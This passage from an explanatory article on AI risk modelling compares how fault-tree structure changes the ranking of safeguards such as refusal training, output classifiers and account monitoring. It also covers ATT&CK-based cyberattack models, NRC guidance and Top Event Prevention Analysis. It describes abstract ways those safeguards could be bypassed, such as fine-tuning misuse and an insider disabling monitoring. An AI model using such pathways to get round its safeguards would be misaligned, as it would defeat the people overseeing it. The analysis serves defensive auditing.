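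Splitting a step into parts can change the other steps' shares if AI helps with one part and hinders another. Suppose the second step has two parts, and AI multiplies the probability of one by 2.5 and of the other by 0.8. The product is still 2, but the absolute values of the two logs add up to more than the log of 2. The first step's share therefore falls from 37 to 26 percent, although the step itself has not changed.

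These shares measure where AI helps attackers, not where defence matters most. A step at which nine in ten attacks fail gets a share of zero if AI doesn't change that failure rate.

In their summary, Murray and colleagues name three tactics that gain the most from AI: Initial Access (getting in), Execution (running malicious code) and Impact (doing the final damage). Their detailed results add Lateral Movement (spreading through a network) and Privilege Escalation (gaining more powerful permissions). The pattern varies a lot between scenarios, and Initial Access has a negative share in some.

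Murray and colleagues suspect that some negative shares come from their estimation method. Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, and a language model playing several experts estimated it in the other eight. The team advises readers to treat the results as directional and not to base decisions on the exact numbers.

Under a measure developed by Borgonovo, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage all contributed similar amounts of uncertainty. This comparison depends less on the list of tactics, because it treats the whole chain of tactics as one factor.

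### Testing the ATT&CK step list

The published rules for using the 14 tactics can move a bottleneck in at least three ways. All the probabilities below are invented.

An attacker may have to use a tactic several times in one attack. Murray and colleagues ask for one probability that covers every use. If Lateral Movement has to succeed three times, with an independent probability of 0.8 each time, its joint probability is 0.51, so it looks harder than a tactic with a probability of 0.6. If the analyst listed each use separately at 0.8, the tactic at 0.6 would be the bottleneck. They note that later uses may be easier once an attacker has found a method that works, which would raise the joint probability.

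To avoid double counting, the modellers sometimes leave out Defense Evasion, or set its probability to 100 percent, and count the attacker's success at avoiding detection under other tactics. For example, they count better evasion of antivirus software under Execution. Suppose AI makes Initial Access 1.5 times as likely to succeed, evasion 1.4 times and the rest of Execution 1.2 times. The table shows the shares when evasion is counted separately and when it is counted under Execution.

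| Tactic | Evasion counted under Execution | Evasion listed separately |
|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 44% | 44% |
| Execution | 56% | 20% |
| Defense Evasion | – | 36% |

The Execution tactic ranks first in one version and last in the other, even though the attack and the help from AI are the same in both. A tactic that a scenario leaves out gets a published share of zero. Execution's high rank in the real results may therefore be partly due to what the team counted as Execution, but confirming that would require the estimates for each scenario.

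To save effort, the team also doesn't estimate AI's effect on any step that already succeeds at least 85 percent of the time. A tactic with a probability of 0.75 is below this limit, so experts would estimate AI's effect on it. If the modeller split it into two equally difficult techniques, each would have a probability of 0.866. Both would be above the limit, and the model would hold them fixed. If AI could have made the tactic certain to succeed, the model would leave out a one-third increase in successful attacks.

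Small omissions like this compound along a chain. If each of fourteen steps has a success rate of exactly 0.85, the whole chain succeeds about 10 percent of the time. Making every step certain to succeed would raise that rate nearly tenfold, but the rule would count none of the increase. The team's other rules limit this problem by keeping it from splitting tactics that nearly always succeed.

A coarser model can identify a different kind of bottleneck. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) divide risk into attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the resulting damage. They identify one primary bottleneck, developing unusually powerful exploits that spread without user action. Such an exploit could help with the ATT&CK tactics of Execution, Privilege Escalation and Lateral Movement, so a model that scores each tactic separately would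 divide the exploit's importance among the three.

Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert reviewer would notice false inputs to a model. They altered three of the model's twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that expert review can catch false probabilities, although the test involved only one reviewer. The model's structure could be tested similarly, by merging two steps or removing one and checking whether the reviewer objects.

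### The workshop on open problems

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. People who worked on each of the four models co-wrote the paper, so some of the criticism comes from the models' builders.

Fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks and influence diagrams each involve different assumptions about how harm develops, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on which suits which risk. If two groups model the same scenario in different formats, their results are hard to compare. Shared lists of steps would help, and ATT&CK is a good starting point for cyberattacks. But biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control have no equivalent, so each team working on those risks has to write its own list.

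Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Dropping the assumption means estimating a correlation for each pair of parameters. Five parameters form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and a model with all 14 ATT&CK tactics would have 91. These estimates may also add so much uncertainty that they defeat the purpose of including the correlations. Jackson and colleagues therefore see a strong practical case for keeping models small.

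Leaving out even a weak correlation can still distort a product of probabilities, as it did for refusal training and the classifier. A smaller model has fewer pairs of events, but the analyst has to decide whether the events in each remaining pair are independent.

Most models also show an attack against a fixed defence, while real defenders respond and attackers change their methods. A modeller could add time steps or feedback, which would require more parameters, or keep the models simple and update them often. Participants worried that the field has too few people and too little money for frequent updates.

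The workshop concluded that many current methods may give only a lower bound on risk because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Nobody has an objective test of when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds poorly suited to showing that a system is safe but valuable for comparing interventions. The example tree gives a reason for caution about such comparisons. Without the fine-tuning pathway, the tree gave a valid lower bound on total risk but ranked monitoring below the classifier on risk achievement worth.

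Participants doubted that current data justify more detailed models. When evidence is sparse or biased, extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make results very sensitive to weak assumptions. Coarser models may be more stable and easier to interpret.

The case for detail is that people can answer narrow questions more easily than broad ones, because judging a whole attack means weighing many factors at once. Murray and colleagues add that smaller steps are easier to match with AI benchmarks, which usually test narrow skills. A single figure for total damage can't show which step a defence would affect, but they say a detailed model can.

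The team also describes drawbacks of splitting a step into smaller ones. An expert who estimates two named methods can't allow for methods that nobody has listed, as they could when estimating "the attacker gets in". Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each small step, so that their combined answers don't describe any one realistic attack. The team therefore splits a step only when it expects better estimates, and keeps to whole tactics for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

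### Rules that require risk modelling

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of analysis without specifying its form. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most explicit of the rules that Jackson and colleagues discuss. It calls on signatories to do both risk modelling and risk estimation for their most advanced models, using "state of the art" methods. The Code doesn't define that term, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is.

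California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, defined partly by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act calls for safety frameworks that address severe harms. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments that involve assessing risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU, California and Seoul texts leave most of the risk assessment method unspecified. One developer could therefore enter its output classifier in a fault tree as a single event and another could split the same classifier into five, without either departing from a prescribed structure.

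## Rebuilding the tree and comparing the rankings

An auditor who receives a single fault tree from a developer can't tell from the importance scores how much of the ranking comes from the safeguards and how much from the way the tree was drawn. The auditor can run a structural check by redrawing the tree in other defensible ways and seeing whether the ranking changes. A spreadsheet is enough for a tree as small as the example.

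1. List the structural assumptions, with the evidence for each. "An attacker needs many answers" is one, and so is "nothing defeats refusal training and the classifier together".
2. Score whole safeguards, setting all the basic events of a safeguard to certain at once. If an event belongs to two safeguards, give it a row of its own.
3. Merge and split the safeguards until they all have a similar level of detail. If the probabilities come from people, ask for each total both as a whole and in parts.
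4. Move each contested safeguard out of its AND gate and back in.
5. Add a shared weakness to each pair of safeguards that the tree treats as independent, keeping every safeguard's total failure probability the same.
6. Remove each pathway in turn, then add plausible missing ones and a residual event.
7. Report the range of ranks for each safeguard and name the assumption that moves it most.

The list from step 1 stays useful after the audit. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues wanted risk modellers to record the evidence for each assumption and their confidence in it, so that the modellers could see which assumptions new information had undermined. They thought that events such as the release of a much more capable AI model should trigger updates, in addition to any regular schedule.

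Steps 4 to 6 change the cut sets, so the auditor has to recalculate from the tree itself. EPRI's *CSA Tutorial* (2026), from the electricity industry's research institute, warns that even setting one event to certain may require recalculating if the software has discarded rare cut sets. A small example in the tutorial illustrates the need for step 6. Its top event has a probability of 0.0101, nearly all of it from a single point of failure, A. Making another event, C, certain raises that probability only to 0.0104, so the tutorial concludes that the top event isn't sensitive to C. If the analyst had left A out of the tree, making C certain would have multiplied the top event's probability by somewhere between three and five.

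### The check on the example tree

The table gives the risk achievement worth (RAW) of the three serving safeguards in ten versions of the example tree. Each version differs from the original by one change, and the probabilities are again invented. Where two safeguards share a weakness, that weakness has a probability of 0.01, and each safeguard's score covers only the weaknesses it doesn't share.

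| Tree | Step | R: refusal training | C: output classifier | M: account monitoring | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 7.0 | 13.7 | 3.7 | C, R, M |
| Classifier split, total still 0.05 | 3 | 7.0 | 13.7 | 3.7 | C, R, M |
| Classifier judged in five parts, total 0.105 | 3 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 4.2 | R, C, M |
| Monitoring outside the AND gate | 4 | 9.2 | 18.3 | 1 | C, R (M has no effect) |
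| Weakness shared by R and C | 5 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 4.4 | C, M, R |
| Weakness shared by R and M | 5 | 5.6 | 14.9 | 3.0 | C, R, M |
| Weakness shared by C and M | 5 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 2.4 | C, R, M |
| Weight theft left out | 6 | 10 | 20 | 5 | C, R, M |
| Residual event added | 6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | C, R, M |
| Fine-tuning misuse added | 6 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | M, C, R |

Weight security has a higher RAW than all three whenever weight theft is in the tree, and no score at all when it isn't. The report from step 7 for the other safeguards would look like this:

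| Safeguard | Original rank | Range of ranks | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | 1 | 1 to 2 | Down: fine-tuning misuse, or a higher estimate of its own failures |
| Refusal training | 2 | 1 to 3 | Up: a higher estimate of the classifier's failures. Down: fine-tuning misuse, or a weakness shared with the classifier |
| Account monitoring | 3 | 1 to no effect | Up: fine-tuning misuse. Down: one harmful answer is enough |

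A decision-maker can conclude that the classifier is a poor candidate for switching off, since losing it does the most or second-most damage of the three safeguards in every tree. Monitoring's rank is unknown, and more careful estimates of the four failure rates won't settle it. But the check has turned a vague dispute about monitoring into three questions a developer can investigate: whether an attacker needs more than one answer, how often customers try to misuse fine-tuning, and whether the classifier misses a larger share of the attacks that get past refusal training than of attacks overall.

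The classifier's result is less secure than the table suggests, because each tree includes only one change. If the auditor adds the fine-tuning pathway and also uses the higher estimate for the classifier, monitoring has a RAW of 4.7, refusal training 3.8 and the classifier 3.7, which puts the classifier last. An auditor should therefore try the changes one at a time, then combine the ones that moved the ranks most.

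Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is even less stable. The three safeguards tie in the original tree, but when two of them share a weakness, the third ranks first. Monitoring ranks first, with 0.845, if refusal training and the classifier share the weakness. Refusal training ranks first, with 0.78, if monitoring and the classifier share it, and the classifier ranks first, with 0.73, if refusal training and monitoring share it. An auditor who tested only one pair would get a clear winner by FV and might not realise that the choice of pair had decided it.

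### Measuring agreement between rankings

Larger trees need some way to summarise how far two rankings agree. A common statistic is Kendall's tau, which compares them pair by pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ number of pairs

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exact opposites. The original tree ranks the serving safeguards C, R, M, and the tree with fine-tuning ranks them M, C, R. The classifier is ahead of refusal training in both, but monitoring has overtaken each of them, so one pair agrees and two disagree:

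tau = (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33

Including weight security, which ranks first in both trees, adds three agreeing pairs and brings tau to (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or +0.33. Adding six minor safeguards that always rank below these four would bring it to 0.91. That looks like near-perfect agreement, even though the trees would still disagree about monitoring exactly as before. A developer could therefore raise its tau by listing more minor safeguards.

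Tau also gives the same weight to a swap at the top of the ranking as to one at the bottom. Judging the classifier in parts swaps R and C, and a weakness shared by R and C swaps R and M. Both new rankings have a tau of 0.33 with the original, but only the first swap changes which safeguard leads.

Three safeguards can be ranked in only six orders, so a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of matching the original. For a short list, it is better to name the reversed pairs than to report tau. For a tree with hundreds of events, tau can help an auditor find which versions of the tree deserve a closer look.

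### Several models and their average

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus at the workshop that AI risk modelling will need several models rather than one unified model, partly because different decisions need different models. A model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold should be clearest around that threshold, while a model for choosing between safeguards has to get the causal pathways right.

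The other reason is that nobody knows which structure is correct. Agreement between models with different assumptions is some reason for confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Jackson and colleagues think agreement on the order of interventions may be more useful than accurate totals. Two models could give very different figures for annual damage and still rank the interventions in the same order. The auditor has to check the order directly, because models can produce similar totals and disagree about the causes, as the DIGMAP teams' models did for their reactor.

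They also suggest averaging the models statistically, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. In Bayesian model averaging, each model gets a weight that reflects how well it predicts, and the combined forecast is the weighted average. This has produced well-calibrated probabilities in weather forecasting.

An average can hide a reversal in the rankings, however. Suppose one analyst thinks a single harmful answer is enough for an attacker, which puts monitoring outside the AND gate. Another thinks attackers need a long time but can also use the fine-tuning service. Their trees give nearly the same top-event probability, 0.0055. If a decision-maker weights the trees equally, the average RAWs are 11.3 for the classifier, 5.9 for refusal training and 2.8 for monitoring. This is the original order, even though monitoring is useless in one tree and ranks first in the other.

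The average is still the right guide if the developer has to spend its money now and the weights are credible. Halving refusal training's failure probability lowers the top-event probability by 0.0025 in the one-answer tree and 0.0005 in the fine-tuning tree, an average of 0.0015. Halving monitoring's failure probability lowers it by 0 and 0.0025, an average of 0.0012, so refusal training is the slightly better choice. But if the developer first found out which tree was right, it could get a reduction of 0.0025 either way, about two thirds more, which it couldn't tell from the averages alone.

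Credible weights are also hard to get. Forecasters can test weather models against new data every day, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened, so weights for those models would be somebody's judgement. Even in nuclear engineering, putting several alternative models into one assessment and weighting them is possible but not typical, according to Drouin and colleagues. The exceptions they give are a major NRC risk study from 1990 and a method for estimating earthquake hazards.

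The workshop proposed Shapley-value stability as another test that needs no record of past accidents. If the inputs' ranking by share of the credit stays the same when different experts supply the estimates, Jackson and colleagues consider the model's structure at least internally coherent, but they don't claim that a stable model is accurate.

A safeguard ranking that holds up when the estimates change may still change with the tree's structure. In the original tree, experts could raise or lower each serving safeguard's failure probability by 30 percent without changing the RAW order. The tree would easily pass a stability test based on RAW, but adding the fine-tuning pathway would still move monitoring from last to first. The test would be more informative if the auditor repeated it on trees with different structures.

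### The US nuclear regulator's guidance

NUREG-1855, by Drouin and colleagues, is the most detailed official guidance on this problem. The NRC still listed the 2017 revision as the latest in August 2026. The guidance distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty: uncertainty about the numbers; model uncertainty, where several approaches are available and none is clearly more correct; and completeness uncertainty, about risks that the model leaves out.

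To address model uncertainty, a plant operator lists the doubtful assumptions behind its whole risk model, keeps those relevant to the decision, and then identifies the "key" ones, which could push the result up to or past the regulator's limit. The operator can skip an assumption that rests on a consensus model, meaning one that is published, peer reviewed and widely adopted. AI risk modellers can't use that exemption yet because they haven't even agreed on whether to use fault trees or Bayesian networks.

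If the doubt concerns the probability of a single basic event, there is a shortcut:

Largest acceptable RAW = largest acceptable total ÷ current total

In the guidance's example, core damage has a frequency of 0.00003 a year and the limit is 0.00005, so the largest acceptable RAW is 1.7. An event with a lower RAW can't push the frequency over the limit, even if it is certain to happen. If the developer in the AI example accepts a top-event probability of up to 0.01, the largest acceptable RAW is 6.7. Monitoring has a RAW of 3.7, so no mistake about its failure rate could push the probability over the limit by itself.

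Drouin and colleagues point out that analysts can use importance measures to explore doubts about probabilities, but not doubts about a model's logical structure. For those, the operator has to rebuild and recalculate the model for each credible alternative. An alternative is credible if it has a sound technical basis, and other analysts' models of the same problem are one source of such alternatives.

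They also warn that assumptions can interact, so that their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. In the example, moving monitoring outside the AND gate adds 0.0040 to the top-event probability, and a weakness shared by refusal training and the classifier adds 0.0017. Together they add 0.0126, more than twice the sum, and raise the total to 0.0141, above the limit of 0.01.

This approach can miss assumptions that change the ranking, because it counts an assumption as key only if it threatens the limit on total risk. Adding fine-tuning misuse raises the total to 0.0055, well below the limit of 0.01, so the pathway wouldn't count as key even though it moves monitoring from last to first. Drouin and colleagues recognise that sorting equipment by importance involves the complete risk model, but leave the treatment of uncertainty in that case to other guidance, including NEI's.

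For risks that nobody has recognised, the NRC relies on defence in depth, safety margins and monitoring of the plant after the decision. An AI developer could treat its residual event similarly, by keeping safeguards that a ranking would drop and by watching for harm that no pathway in the tree explains.

### Choosing a set of safeguards instead of ranking them

In its 2000 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards advised that the expert panels who sort a plant's equipment should see the results of alternative methods as well as importance scores. It noted that some operators had replaced importance measures with Top Event Prevention Analysis, which the committee thought might have desirable defence-in-depth characteristics.

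An analyst using this method looks for a set of safeguards that is enough to prevent the top event, rather than scoring safeguards one at a time. Youngblood and Le Blanc (2018), in *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack*, date it to the late 1980s. It was originally meant to identify a part of a facility's equipment that would be enough to support the safety case if it received special care. Youngblood (1998), in *Applying risk models to formulation of safety cases*, presented it as an alternative to importance measures, which are hard to interpret when engineers use them to classify components. It never became common. Youngblood (2024), in *Multiattribute Top Event Prevention Analysis*, credits the engineer David Blanchard with rescuing it "from obscurity" and helping to develop the commercial software it requires.

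The analyst starts from the minimal cut sets and chooses a level of prevention. At level 1, the chosen set has to contain at least one event from every cut set. At level 2, it has to contain at least two, in case one of the protections fails. The analyst lists the ways to satisfy this for each cut set, combines the lists and removes anything unnecessary. The results are the prevention sets. Each is sufficient by itself, so everything outside the chosen set could fail without causing the top event.

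The original tree has the cut sets {R, C, M} and {W}. At level 1, any one of the three serving safeguards is enough for the first cut set, while the second requires weight security. The table compares the results for five trees.

| Tree | Minimal cut sets | Prevention sets, level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | {R, C, M}, {W} | {R, W}, {C, W}, {M, W} |
| Monitoring outside the AND gate | {R, C}, {W} | {R, W}, {C, W} |
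| Weakness J shared by R and C | {J, M}, {R′, C′, M}, {W} | {M, W}, {J, R′, W}, {J, C′, W} |
| Fine-tuning misuse F | {R, C, M}, {F, M}, {W} | {M, W}, {F, R, W}, {F, C, W} |
| Residual event U | {R, C, M}, {W}, {U} | {R, U, W}, {C, U, W}, {M, U, W} |

No pair of safeguards works in all of the first four trees. Monitoring and weight security fail if one harmful answer is enough, and the classifier and weight security fail if attackers can use fine-tuning. But monitoring and weight security work in all four trees when combined with either the classifier or refusal training. Knowing this is more useful than knowing monitoring's range of ranks, because a developer that can't tell which tree is right can still see that it should keep monitoring. In the fifth tree, no combination of the four safeguards is enough, because none of them affects one of its pathways.

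Level 2 is impossible in all of these trees because {W} contains only one event. To reach it, the developer would need a second barrier against the misuse of stolen weights.

The method also works without attack probabilities. In *Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application*, Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconeasa (2024) used it to decide which circuit breakers in a hypothetical nuclear plant to protect from cyberattack. They couldn't justify a probability for an attack on any particular breaker, so they assigned a probability of 1 to each of about 450 ways of disrupting a breaker. The number of minimal cut sets rose from 36,000 to 7.5 million. At level 2, protecting against 149 of 451 disruptions was enough to meet their criterion for core damage. The software found more than 100,000 alternative prevention sets, and they chose one with the fewest breaker disruptions.

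Top Event Prevention Analysis also depends on the tree's structure, though it handles some of that dependence better than importance scores do. Youngblood and Le Blanc show that when one failure is split into two under an OR gate, protecting the component means preventing both. The classifier therefore can't drop out merely because someone described it in more detail. But if the analyst picks the set with the fewest events, splitting the classifier into five events counts against it, because protecting it takes five events and protecting refusal training takes one. Choosing by cost, which Youngblood and Le Blanc also suggest, avoids this problem if the costs are realistic.

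An AND split creates a different problem. If the analyst draws the classifier as two programs that must both fail, those two alone satisfy level 2 for the main pathway. They count as two layers of protection in the tree, even if both learned from the same data.

Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024) say in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* that the method needs a "notionally complete" set of scenarios, because preventing only some of the routes to a harm doesn't prevent the harm. They also warn about single causes that can produce every failure in a cut set. In the example, if J defeats both refusal training and the classifier, and one harmful answer is enough, {J} becomes a cut set. Any adequate set of safeguards then has to include protection against J, but an analyst who left J out of the tree won't know that.

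### Weaknesses of the check

An auditor can pick versions of the tree to suit a conclusion. Monitoring comes first in one row of the table only because the probability chosen for fine-tuning misuse, 0.02, is just above the crossover point of 0.0184. This kind of selection is harder if auditors report the crossover point instead of a single result, and if they write down the versions, with a reason for each, before calculating any scores. Counting the versions in which each safeguard leads is also unreliable. The classifier leads in eight of the ten trees, but five more trees that include fine-tuning would change that count without adding any evidence.

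It also matters who chooses the alternative trees, because a developer checking its own tree has an interest in which alternatives count as defensible. Jackson and colleagues argue that the same organisation shouldn't both provide services to AI developers and later audit them, and participants at the workshop wanted outside evaluators to be able to challenge and extend developers' models.

More seriously, all the versions can omit the same pathway. None of the ten trees includes an employee who switches off both the classifier and monitoring, which would leave only refusal training on the main service. Adding that pathway with an invented probability of 0.02 gives refusal training a RAW of 8.7, compared with 6.4 for the classifier and 2.1 for monitoring. Refusal training comes first in only one row of the table, and for an unrelated reason. Agreement among the ten trees did not guard against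 this omission, because one person drew them all from the same starting point. Asking a second team to list pathways without seeing the first tree would be a better test than having the same auditor draw an eleventh version, although both teams could still miss the same pathway.

Drouin and colleagues acknowledge that changing a model's logic and recalculating it can take significant resources. They allow an operator to skip this if a rough upper limit shows that the change couldn't matter. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Five yes-or-no choices about structure give 32 trees, and ten give 1,024. Trying ten changes one at a time takes only ten recalculations, but it would have missed the combination that puts the classifier last.

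The calculations are quick for a tree with a handful of safeguards. Most of the time goes into finding plausible probabilities for the new events. An auditor can reduce that work by calculating the probability at which the ranking would change, then asking only whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower. For example, monitoring overtakes refusal training when the weakness shared by refusal training and the classifier occurs in about one attack in 170. A developer may be able to tell whether its own rate is above or below that from a few thousand joint tests of the two safeguards.
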